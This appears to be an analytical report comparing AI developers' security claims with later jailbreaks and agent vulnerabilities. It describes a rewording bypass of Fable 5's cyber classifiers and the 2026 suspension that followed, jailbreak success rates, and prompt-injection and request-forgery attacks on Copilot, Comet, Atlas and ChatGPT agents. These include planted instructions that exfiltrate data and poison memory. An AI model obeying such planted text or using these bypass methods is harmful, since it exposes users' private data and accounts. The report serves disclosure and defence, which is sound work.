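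Anthropic's launch post had already drawn both distinctions. It described the classifiers as separate from the model and defined the danger as help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, so the company wasn't narrowing its claim after the attack. However, outsiders can't check its reply, because they have only the screenshots while Anthropic has the usage records. On the public evidence, Pliny may well have overcome the model's own refusals but didn't refute the claim about universal jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's account doesn't mention a fix.

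### Amazon's bypass and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a different bypass. The fullest independent description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

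According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack the repair is meant to stop.

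The Financial Express article *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch. The government had reportedly asked Amazon for feedback on the model. On Friday evening, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone.

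Accounts conflict about the hours before the order. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat.

Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, but said it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said officials had never raised it in their talks. The public evidence therefore shows that the safeguards could be bypassed, but not that anyone used the method against a victim.

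### Whether a narrow bypass refutes the claim

The Amazon finding doesn't contradict the bug bounty statement, which concerned universal jailbreaks, because nobody has shown that the Amazon method worked across a wide range of forbidden requests. The method also falls outside the partner's test of single messages, since the researchers needed several steps. The broader description of the safeguards as robust enough for general release is more open to challenge, because a simple change of wording got the model to do something it had just refused to do.

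In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. In the launch post, it had mentioned only making "any remaining jailbreaks" slow and costly. In context, that phrase probably referred to universal jailbreaks, so the two versions may mean the same thing. But a reader of the launch post could reasonably have expected narrow jailbreaks to be slow and costly too.

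Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. In its first statement, Anthropic said other models could find the flaws without any bypass.

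These tests are good evidence that the Amazon demonstration itself added little danger, but weaker evidence about the method, because the researchers used known and planted flaws, which may have been easy to find. A more informative test would apply the same rewording to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 then found them, the bypass would have released the capability the safeguards were meant to contain. Anthropic said the method "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

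Moussouris went further and argued that this wasn't a bypass. She wrote that defenders need to be able to ask a model to repair code and test the repair, and that a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although by her account the other signatories hadn't read the paper. She is persuasive about the value of the capability, but Fable 5 had refused to look for flaws when asked directly and then did so when the task was described differently, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic also called it a bypass, while placing it among the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

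Anthropic also objected to the standard it believed the government had applied. It argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer. UK AISI's testing supports this argument, since by late 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in every system it had tested. A rule against any jailbreaks would therefore also block many models with weaker safeguards than Fable 5.

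That is a strong objection to the recall, but it doesn't bear on whether Anthropic described its safeguards accurately. A government could also set a stricter standard only for models with unusually dangerous abilities. Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos-class models from the public because of such abilities. It is unclear whether the directive followed such a standard, because Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the decision was about national security at all, citing the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

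The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The safeguards didn't reliably stop users from getting borderline security help by rewording a request, but no public evidence shows that anyone bypassed them to use the model's most dangerous abilities.

### Return with a new classifier

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier that, according to the company, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised government partners earlier access to some future models and their safeguards.

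Anthropic said that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the department's order.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found the first version too restrictive. In July, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued for giving defenders broad access as quickly as possible.

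The security benefit of the repair is also uncertain. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. For those flaws, the repair may only change which model answers, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request. The repair would help more with harder flaws that Fable 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't.

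Fable 5 was later attacked on a much larger scale in an independent study. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, whose security laboratory built the free attack software. One method searched adaptively through a growing tree of possible prompts, keeping the promising branches. The other reworded each request once, using persuasion, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the response as harmful.

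| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, attack success | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording, attack success | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity requests only, both methods | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5 resisted attacks best in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had made its strongest claims. Only four attempts across the two methods succeeded there. It did far worse on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded, but the launch claims about jailbreaks didn't cover that subject.

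Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not responding to some attempts. Among attempts that drew a response, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. These adjusted rates are more useful to a researcher studying how the model behaves once it engages, but for someone choosing a product, a blocked request still counts as protection. Franco didn't reproduce a full product's filters and monitoring, and these might have stopped more attacks.

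Attempts to persuade Fable 5.1 succeeded much more often than attempts against its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the increase. But the success rate of child safety attacks using the adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker alone wouldn't cause. The update seems to have improved protection in one area and weakened it in others, so a customer couldn't have predicted Fable 5.1's performance from the results for Fable 5.

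### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's finding was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be to warrant action. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with feedback from partners, which scores jailbreaks related to cybersecurity on four axes. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

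| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
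| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon.

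Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of software. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, which means before it became public in December 2021. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

If other models could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, as Anthropic says, the bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. That rating would apply even though the technique is now about as easy to discover as possible, since Kahn (2026) reported the three-word prompt in Fortune three days after the suspension began.

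Measuring capability gain against other tools makes sense for a single jailbreak, because blocking help that is freely available elsewhere protects few people. But it could produce a worse result across the industry. If three companies sell models that will write the same exploit, each can score its own failure as zero by pointing to the other two. The scale could address this by recording whether the other models also need a jailbreak, and by fixing the date and list of models for comparison.

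Developers would also have an incentive to score their own failures leniently. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon bypass was minor at most, but saw the scale as part of an attempt to write rules for the whole industry. It noted that the named partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google but not OpenAI. A scale drafted by developers could still be useful if outsiders did the scoring. Amazon's finding would make a good first case because Amazon and the company that repaired the bypass are both partners in the project.

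### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and reported about 5,000 hours of red teaming. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI didn't say that nobody had succeeded in breaking the safeguards, so a later jailbreak couldn't contradict its statement. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, announced a jailbreak within about a day. Its researchers used a story, developed over several turns, to get the model to give instructions for an incendiary weapon. The demonstration showed that a gradual approach could work, but not how often.

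SPLX, which sells automated red teaming, tried more than 1,000 attack prompts in the same week and called GPT-5 nearly unusable for businesses without added protection. The model did worst with no system prompt, which is a fair test for a company building its own product but weak evidence about ChatGPT. Both firms stood to gain customers from alarming results, which doesn't make the results false but is a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat.

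The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, emphasizing its reasoning ability rather than its resistance to misuse. Eleven days later, Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests drawn from a standard test set. DeepSeek had made no security claim that this result contradicted. Anyone could download R1's parameters, so a later fix wouldn't change copies people already had.

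*aiXamine* (2026) later compared both models and several others, scoring each model's resistance to three types of attack on a scale where 100 is best. One of these, an adaptive attack called PAIR, uses a second model to rewrite each prompt after a refusal.

| Model | Direct jailbreaks | Requests in cipher | Adaptive attack (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 |
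| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 61.1 | 11.1 |

GPT-5 resisted the adaptive attack much better than Grok 4 or Gemini 3, despite the alarm during its launch week. R1's score of 83 for direct jailbreaks also looks far better than its result in Cisco's test, although the two tests used different requests and methods. Several of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 98 or 99 against PAIR, higher than Claude 4.5. Researchers published PAIR in 2023, so newer models may have learned to resist it specifically. A high score against it doesn't show how well a model would resist an attack devised after the model's release.

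## Agents, assistants and AI browsers: flaws found after release

Besides a model, an assistant or AI browser has link filters, login sessions, stored files, approval settings and connections to other services, and researchers have found flaws in all of these. In some cases, the model followed instructions that an outsider had planted. In others, the developer had made an ordinary software mistake, and the AI features made the consequences worse. Developers have known for decades how to correct most ordinary mistakes, but nobody can yet reliably stop a model from following planted instructions.

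### Microsoft Recall, criticised before its release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new class of Windows PCs. Recall takes frequent snapshots of the screen and extracts the text so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft said the snapshots were encrypted and stayed on the PC, and that a hacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in to see them.

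Security researchers were examining early versions of Recall within days. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that it kept the extracted text in a database that any program running under the user's account could read. Disk encryption protects the data if a laptop is stolen while switched off, but not from a malicious program that runs while the user is signed in. Such a program could have let a remote attacker copy months of the user's reading and typing at once, which refuted Microsoft's claim that a hacker would need the device. The flaw was an ordinary failure to protect stored data, and an attacker could exploit it without tricking a model.

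On 7 June 2024, Microsoft made Recall optional and promised to keep the database encrypted until the user confirmed their identity with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. A week later, it postponed the release. Volunteer testers received the redesigned version in November, and Microsoft made it generally available on 25 April 2025. Microsoft never shipped the original design to customers, so nobody could use its flaw against them.

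Later findings were less serious. Journalists who tested the new version found that a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers still missed some. The filter will probably always make some mistakes because it has to recognise sensitive text in any layout, whereas the encryption doesn't depend on what the text means.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When Microsoft (2023) introduced it on 16 March 2023, the company said that Copilot "automatically inherits" a customer's security and privacy policies. It also said that its permission system "ensures that data won't leak across user groups" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2023). In September, Microsoft (2023) promised that Copilot would have "enterprise-grade security" and said that business data in Bing Chat Enterprise,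 the chatbot on which it had built Copilot, "will not leak outside the organization". Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arrives Today* repeated the promise of enterprise-grade security when organisations got access that November.

In January 2025, the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a Copilot user's data by sending one email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker needed no account in the victim's organisation and could reach emails and files the victim had permission to read.

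*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several protections. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed the email because it was worded like a normal business request to a human reader. When Copilot later retrieved the email, it followed the instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Copilot's filter removed most outside links but missed one way of writing them. The chat window then automatically loaded the address as an image. A browser policy should have blocked images from unapproved sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

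The planted text started the theft, but the data leaked through ordinary mistakes in how the product handled links and images. If Microsoft had fixed the link filter or the list of trusted services, Copilot might still have followed the instructions in the email, but this version of the attack would not have worked without a click.

Reports accurately called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, since the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link. But according to Reddy and Gujral, the victim did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. People buy Copilot to ask it such questions, so this condition would have given little protection.

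Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral also report no sign of exploitation in the wild, though they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use. The theft was a demonstration. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, considered the attack less new than the headlines suggested and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

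EchoLeak didn't literally refute the claim about user groups, because Copilot read only what the victim was allowed to read, and the data then left the organisation altogether. Microsoft had said that this would not happen with Bing Chat Enterprise. It had not made the same promise about Copilot, but a customer who knew that Copilot was built on that product could reasonably have expected the same protection. EchoLeak therefore narrows Microsoft's claims about Copilot, though "enterprise-grade security" is too vague for any attack to refute.

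Microsoft took months to repair the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. He considered five months very long for such a flaw, and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of problem. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May, about four months after the report. They add that Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly gave customers a way to keep Copilot from using outside messages.

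A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to steal data from Copilot. According to The Next Web, the attack, called SearchLeak, combined three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search and began with one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. It could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft assigned it a CVE record on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical.

### Perplexity Comet and its repeated repairs

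Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025. Comet has an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms while the user is logged in to other sites. Perplexity marketed Comet mainly on what the agent could do, and the later disputes did not involve any launch claim about its resistance to attack.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a prompt injection flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser on 25 July. Its researchers planted instructions in a comment on a web page. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent fetched a login code from the user's email and passed it on, which allowed an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity made a first repair within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. Brave thought a later repair had worked, published its findings on 20 August, and then discovered that the flaw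 still wasn't fully fixed. In October, Brave published a variant of the attack that hid the instructions in images, as text too faint for people to notice.

On 22 October, the security company Zenity reported a more serious attack. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a normal-looking calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent searched the user's computer, opened a private file and sent its contents to a website controlled by the attacker. In one version, Comet warned the user only after sending the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

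Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes another attack in the same family, which Zenity called PleaseFix. The attack used the agent's access to a password manager to steal stored logins or take over the user's password manager account. It didn't need a flaw in the password manager because the agent already had permission to use it. Zenity's file-theft demonstration used dummy credentials, and neither account mentions a real victim.

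Zenity's researchers tested the hidden instructions repeatedly on their own accounts, improving them until the instructions worked with many different user requests. An attacker could do the same and then send the real victim a single invitation. A developer who watches for repeated failed attacks on one account wouldn't notice anything unusual about the victim's account. But Zenity points out that the developer might notice the practice runs, since they produce a lot of suspicious activity.

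Perplexity took the report seriously but responded slowly. Bugcrowd, which handled the report, gave it the highest severity rating after 30 days, and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw to Zenity after 43. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix that stopped the agent from opening addresses on the user's own computer. Four days later, Zenity found that writing the address differently got around the fix. Perplexity closed that gap on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed the new fix two days later.

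Ordinary code enforces the new limit, so it applies regardless of the model's input or output. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, but Zenity considers this a weaker protection. Limits in code can also have gaps, as the January bypass showed. That gap was in how the browser recognised an address, which programmers can check and correct more easily than a model's misreadings of an unlimited variety of text.

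### ChatGPT Atlas, launched with a warning

OpenAI released its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025, the day before Zenity reported its attack on Comet. Unlike Microsoft with Copilot, OpenAI warned users about prompt injection at launch. Its promise about users' accounts applied only to the logged-out mode.

The planted-text demonstrations that followed within days didn't test that promise, so they didn't refute any claim. In the ordinary logged-in mode, though, a manipulated agent could potentially read or change anything in the accounts the user had open.

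Atlas also had an ordinary web flaw. Within a week of its release, the security company LayerX reported that a malicious page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery. The page used the victim's logged-in session to send a request the victim never intended. The planted instructions would then influence ChatGPT in later conversations, including in other browsers.

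In December, OpenAI described an attack its automated red team had found. The user had asked the agent only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI retrained the model against this and similar attacks, and said the updated agent detected the planted instructions. The attacks on Atlas published in its first months were demonstrations and caused no known theft.

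### AgentForger and a forged request

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which carry out tasks across a company's email, chat and documents. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) told customers that "you stay in control" and that they would decide which tools an agent could use and when it needed approval. It also mentioned safeguards to help an agent follow the user's instructions when it encountered a prompt injection. A week later, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) said that any action that changes something, such as sending an email, required human approval by default, although the agent's builder could change this.

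On 4 June, Zenity Labs reported an attack it called AgentForger, in which one click on a link to OpenAI's site could create an agent that worked for the attacker. Normally, an employee describes the agent in a conversation, connects it to tools, checks its settings and publishes it. The flaw let an attacker put a description in the link, and the page acted on it as soon as the employee opened the link.

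This was also cross-site request forgery, which usually makes a single unwanted change, such as a new email address on the victim's account. OpenAI's page didn't check that the request came from the site's own pages or ask the user to confirm it, though both have long been standard defences.

The forged request in AgentForger did far more damage than changing an email address would. It created an agent that could use every service the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, so no new permission screen appeared. The request's instructions also turned off the approval requirement for email and set the agent to run every five minutes. A preview feature ran the agent on the employee's real accounts, although users might have taken it for a harmless trial. The attacker could then email the agent further tasks, even if the employee never opened ChatGPT again.

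In Zenity's demonstration, described in The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent mapped the organisation and found a board presentation about planned layoffs, a file of employees' pay and a database password that someone had posted in a chat. It also sent colleagues a link to a fake login page from the employee's own account. Zenity also tested a request for approval of a $242,500 bank transfer.

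OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. According to Zenity, the flaw had until then affected every organisation whose employees used workspace agents with connected services. Zenity's tests are the only use of the flaw described in published accounts.

AgentForger refuted OpenAI's claim that users would decide what their agents could do, because an attacker could make those decisions after one click. It only partly undermined the claim about approval by default. Approval was the default, but the instructions that the approval step was meant to limit could turn that step off. The attack didn't test the safeguards against prompt injection, because the attacker wrote the agent's instructions and didn't need to turn the agent against them.

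Removing the link's instructions addresses one of the two causes Zenity named. The other is that the builder, which accepts instructions in plain language, could also change its own approval settings. If it still can, another way of getting text into the builder might have the same effect. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring people to change those settings themselves, on a page the model can't control.

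### How long the repairs took

The intervals below run from each product's general release. If a source gives only a month, the table shows a range or an approximate figure.

| Flaw | Released | Reported | Fixed | Made public | Release to report | Report to fix | Fix to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall's readable database | 25 April 2025 (announced 20 May 2024) | In public, late May 2024 | Redesign announced 7 June 2024 | Late May 2024 | Before release | About a week | Public before the fix |
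| EchoLeak | 1 November 2023 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About 14 months | About 4 months | 11–41 days |
| Comet, Brave's first report | 9 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 13 August 2025, incomplete | 20 August 2025 | 16 days | 19 days | 7 days |
| Comet, theft of local files | 9 July 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 105 days | 112 days | 20 days |
| Atlas, first demonstrations | 21 October 2025 | In public, within days | No single fix | October 2025 | Within days | – | – |
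| AgentForger | 22 April 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | July 2026 | 43 days | 4 days | 23–53 days |

The publication date for the theft of local files comes from a press release by Zenity (2026). The Decoder dates the builder in the AgentForger case to 2025, which would make the first interval longer. It may be referring to a different product, because The Hacker News describes Agent Builder as a drag-and-drop tool that OpenAI plans to withdraw in November 2026, while Zenity attacked a builder that works through conversation.

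The time from release to report is a poor measure of how long a product resists attack. EchoLeak's 14 months include a long period before Aim began its research, which Gruss said took about three months. Microsoft also kept changing Copilot, so some of the features involved may have been much newer than the product.

The time from report to fix is more informative, but it includes administrative delays. Perplexity's 112 days, for example, include the 43 days before it contacted Zenity. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days because it could delete one feature that users hardly needed. Ordinary flaws can take much longer to fix when they stem from the whole design. Microsoft announced changes to Recall within about a week of the first detailed criticism, but took another 322 days to release the redesigned product.

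### Which flaws come back

EchoLeak, both sets of attacks on Comet and the early demonstrations against Atlas relied on planted text. The attacks on Recall and AgentForger needed only ordinary software mistakes. Planted text was the more common cause among these five products, but five well-known cases can't establish how common each kind of flaw is in general. Many attacks also need both planted text and a software mistake. EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot hadn't followed the planted instructions, and it would have needed a click if the browser policy had worked.

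A fix can be permanent if the product never needs the dangerous ability. Comet's agent can accept meetings without opening private files on the user's computer, and people can build workspace agents without links that carry instructions. Developers can completely remove access to those files and support for those links, then check that both are gone. A later update might bring the flaw back, but a simple automatic test would catch it.

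Planted text is harder to deal with because an email assistant has to read messages from strangers. The developer can block particular ways of sending data out, but attackers look for others. Radware, another security company, showed this with two attacks on ChatGPT. It reported the first, ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw. Radware reported the second attack 23 days later.

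According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had forbidden ChatGPT to alter web addresses because earlier attacks had stolen data by adding it to them. The new attack leaked data without altering any addresses. It could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so that the theft continued in later conversations, and use the victim's contacts to spread to other people. OpenAI had separated memory from connected services to prevent attacks that combined them, but the separation was incomplete.

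OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the flaw was reported. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware didn't give details of the fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI blocked the attack with ordinary code or trained the model to recognise one more kind of attack, which would probably be a less durable fix.

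In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that the attacks shared one underlying flaw, but one of them exploited what looks more like an ordinary software mistake. Manifold Security found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the browser, didn't check whether a click came from the user. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

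Anthropic could fix this by checking where a click came from, but that wouldn't change how well Claude resists planted text. In both this attack and AgentForger, the product treated an action in the user's session as proof that the user wanted it. New agent products will probably have many such mistakes at first, because their developers are connecting powerful tools to interfaces that nobody has attacked before. These mistakes should become rarer as each product matures, unless the developer adds new features faster than it fixes old ones.

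Some of the researchers think repairing individual flaws can't be enough. Gruss told Goldman that agents process trusted and untrusted data "in the same ‘thought process’", and that the long-term solution is to redesign them. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said the weakness is inherent in agentic systems. The researchers are probably right about agents that are free to act on whatever they read. But Perplexity's repair shows that a developer can protect something valuable without solving the general problem, by barring the agent from it in advance.

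### Who finds the flaws

Most of these reports come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Aim, Zenity, Radware, Varonis, LayerX and Manifold sell security products or services, and Brave competes with Comet and Atlas. Radware's ZombieAgent post invites readers to test its own protection for agents. Aim was offering its clients temporary protection against flaws like EchoLeak when Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" to run a company adopting agents.

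This gives the companies a reason to choose dramatic names and stress the worst possible outcome, but there is good evidence that the main flaws were real. Microsoft assigned CVE records to EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Perplexity reproduced the attack on local files, Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, and OpenAI accepted and fixed AgentForger. The developers' replies mostly do not dispute the flaw or the method. Microsoft thanked Aim and stressed that it had acted before customers suffered any harm.

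Claims about how often an attack works deserve more caution. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of its attack succeeded 100% of the time, but its post doesn't give the number of attempts. Claims that nobody was harmed are also hard to check, because the developer usually holds the only records. EchoLeak's planted email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. A real theft might therefore have gone unnoticed, perhaps even by Microsoft.

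Academic work only partly solves the problem of independence. Reddy and Gujral work at George Washington University and have no product to sell, but their description of EchoLeak relies heavily on Aim's account. They analyze which protections failed and why, but don't retest the flaw.

### A design that outsiders can inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a better record so far, although Apple makes a narrower claim for it. The system handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. When Apple announced the system in June 2024, it said that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, could see the data sent to it.

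Apple's security claim for Private Cloud Compute rests on the system's design. The user's device encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it, and it refuses to use a server unless the server's software appears in a public log. The server deletes the data after it responds, and Apple's administrators cannot log in to view it. In October 2024, Apple published a security guide and some of the source code, and released a version of the system that researchers could run on their own Macs. It also offered up to $1 million for the most serious attacks and up to $250,000 for one that extracts users' requests.

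No serious break of the central promise appears to have become public in the first year after that. This is better evidence of security than it would be for a closed product, because the rewards are large and researchers can study the software at home. The evidence is still limited, because outsiders don't know how many skilled people tried or for how long, and Apple could have repaired some flaws privately.

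Apple's promise is also easier to keep than a promise about an agent's behaviour, because encryption and ordinary software can control who can read a request. Apple didn't claim that a model on those servers would ignore planted text, so its record isn't evidence that anyone has solved that problem. Recall is a closer comparison, because Microsoft also made a claim about who could read the user's data. Researchers showed that claim was wrong after only days with an early version.

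## Counts of disclosed AI vulnerabilities and what they leave out

A handful of well-known products can't show how common security flaws are across AI systems. Several security companies have tried to find out by counting records in CVE, the public list of vulnerabilities. Their totals for 2025 range from 13 to 2,130, mainly because the companies define an AI vulnerability differently. Many successful attacks on AI systems never receive a CVE record.

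### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

A CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation permitted to issue CVE identifiers. When someone reports a flaw, the authority decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, assigns it a number and publishes a short description. Hundreds of organisations do this, including large developers that issue records for their own products. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* stresses how much this process depends on people, since the authorities argue over what counts as a vulnerability and may lack the capacity to process every report.

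A change in one authority's habits can therefore change the total. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, gives the example of Linux, whose developers became a numbering authority in February 2024. They then issued records for thousands of bug fixes they had copied into older versions. This would have raised the totals for 2024 and 2025 even if Linux was as secure as before.

CVE records are most useful to people who install software, because they show which versions have a flaw and whether to update. When a developer fixes a chatbot on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the developer can do it without telling anyone. Some developers publish a record anyway, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant.

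A model's behaviour is harder still to record. Suppose a model follows planted instructions in 2% of attempts before retraining and 1% afterwards. A CVE record normally separates versions with a flaw from versions without it, but the retrained model doesn't fit clearly into either group. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether the CVE programme can capture AI flaws adequately.

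Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts 50 vulnerability records for Anthropic's Claude. All concern flaws in the tools around the model, such as the coding agent Claude Code, which runs commands and reads files. None concerns the model itself, although contestants and researchers have repeatedly got Claude models to follow planted text or answer forbidden requests.

### What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

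A flaw usually gets a record only after someone accepts the finder's report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than a contact address.

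Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The share was higher among companies that make models, but still only about half. The table shows how often policies explicitly included or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
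| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

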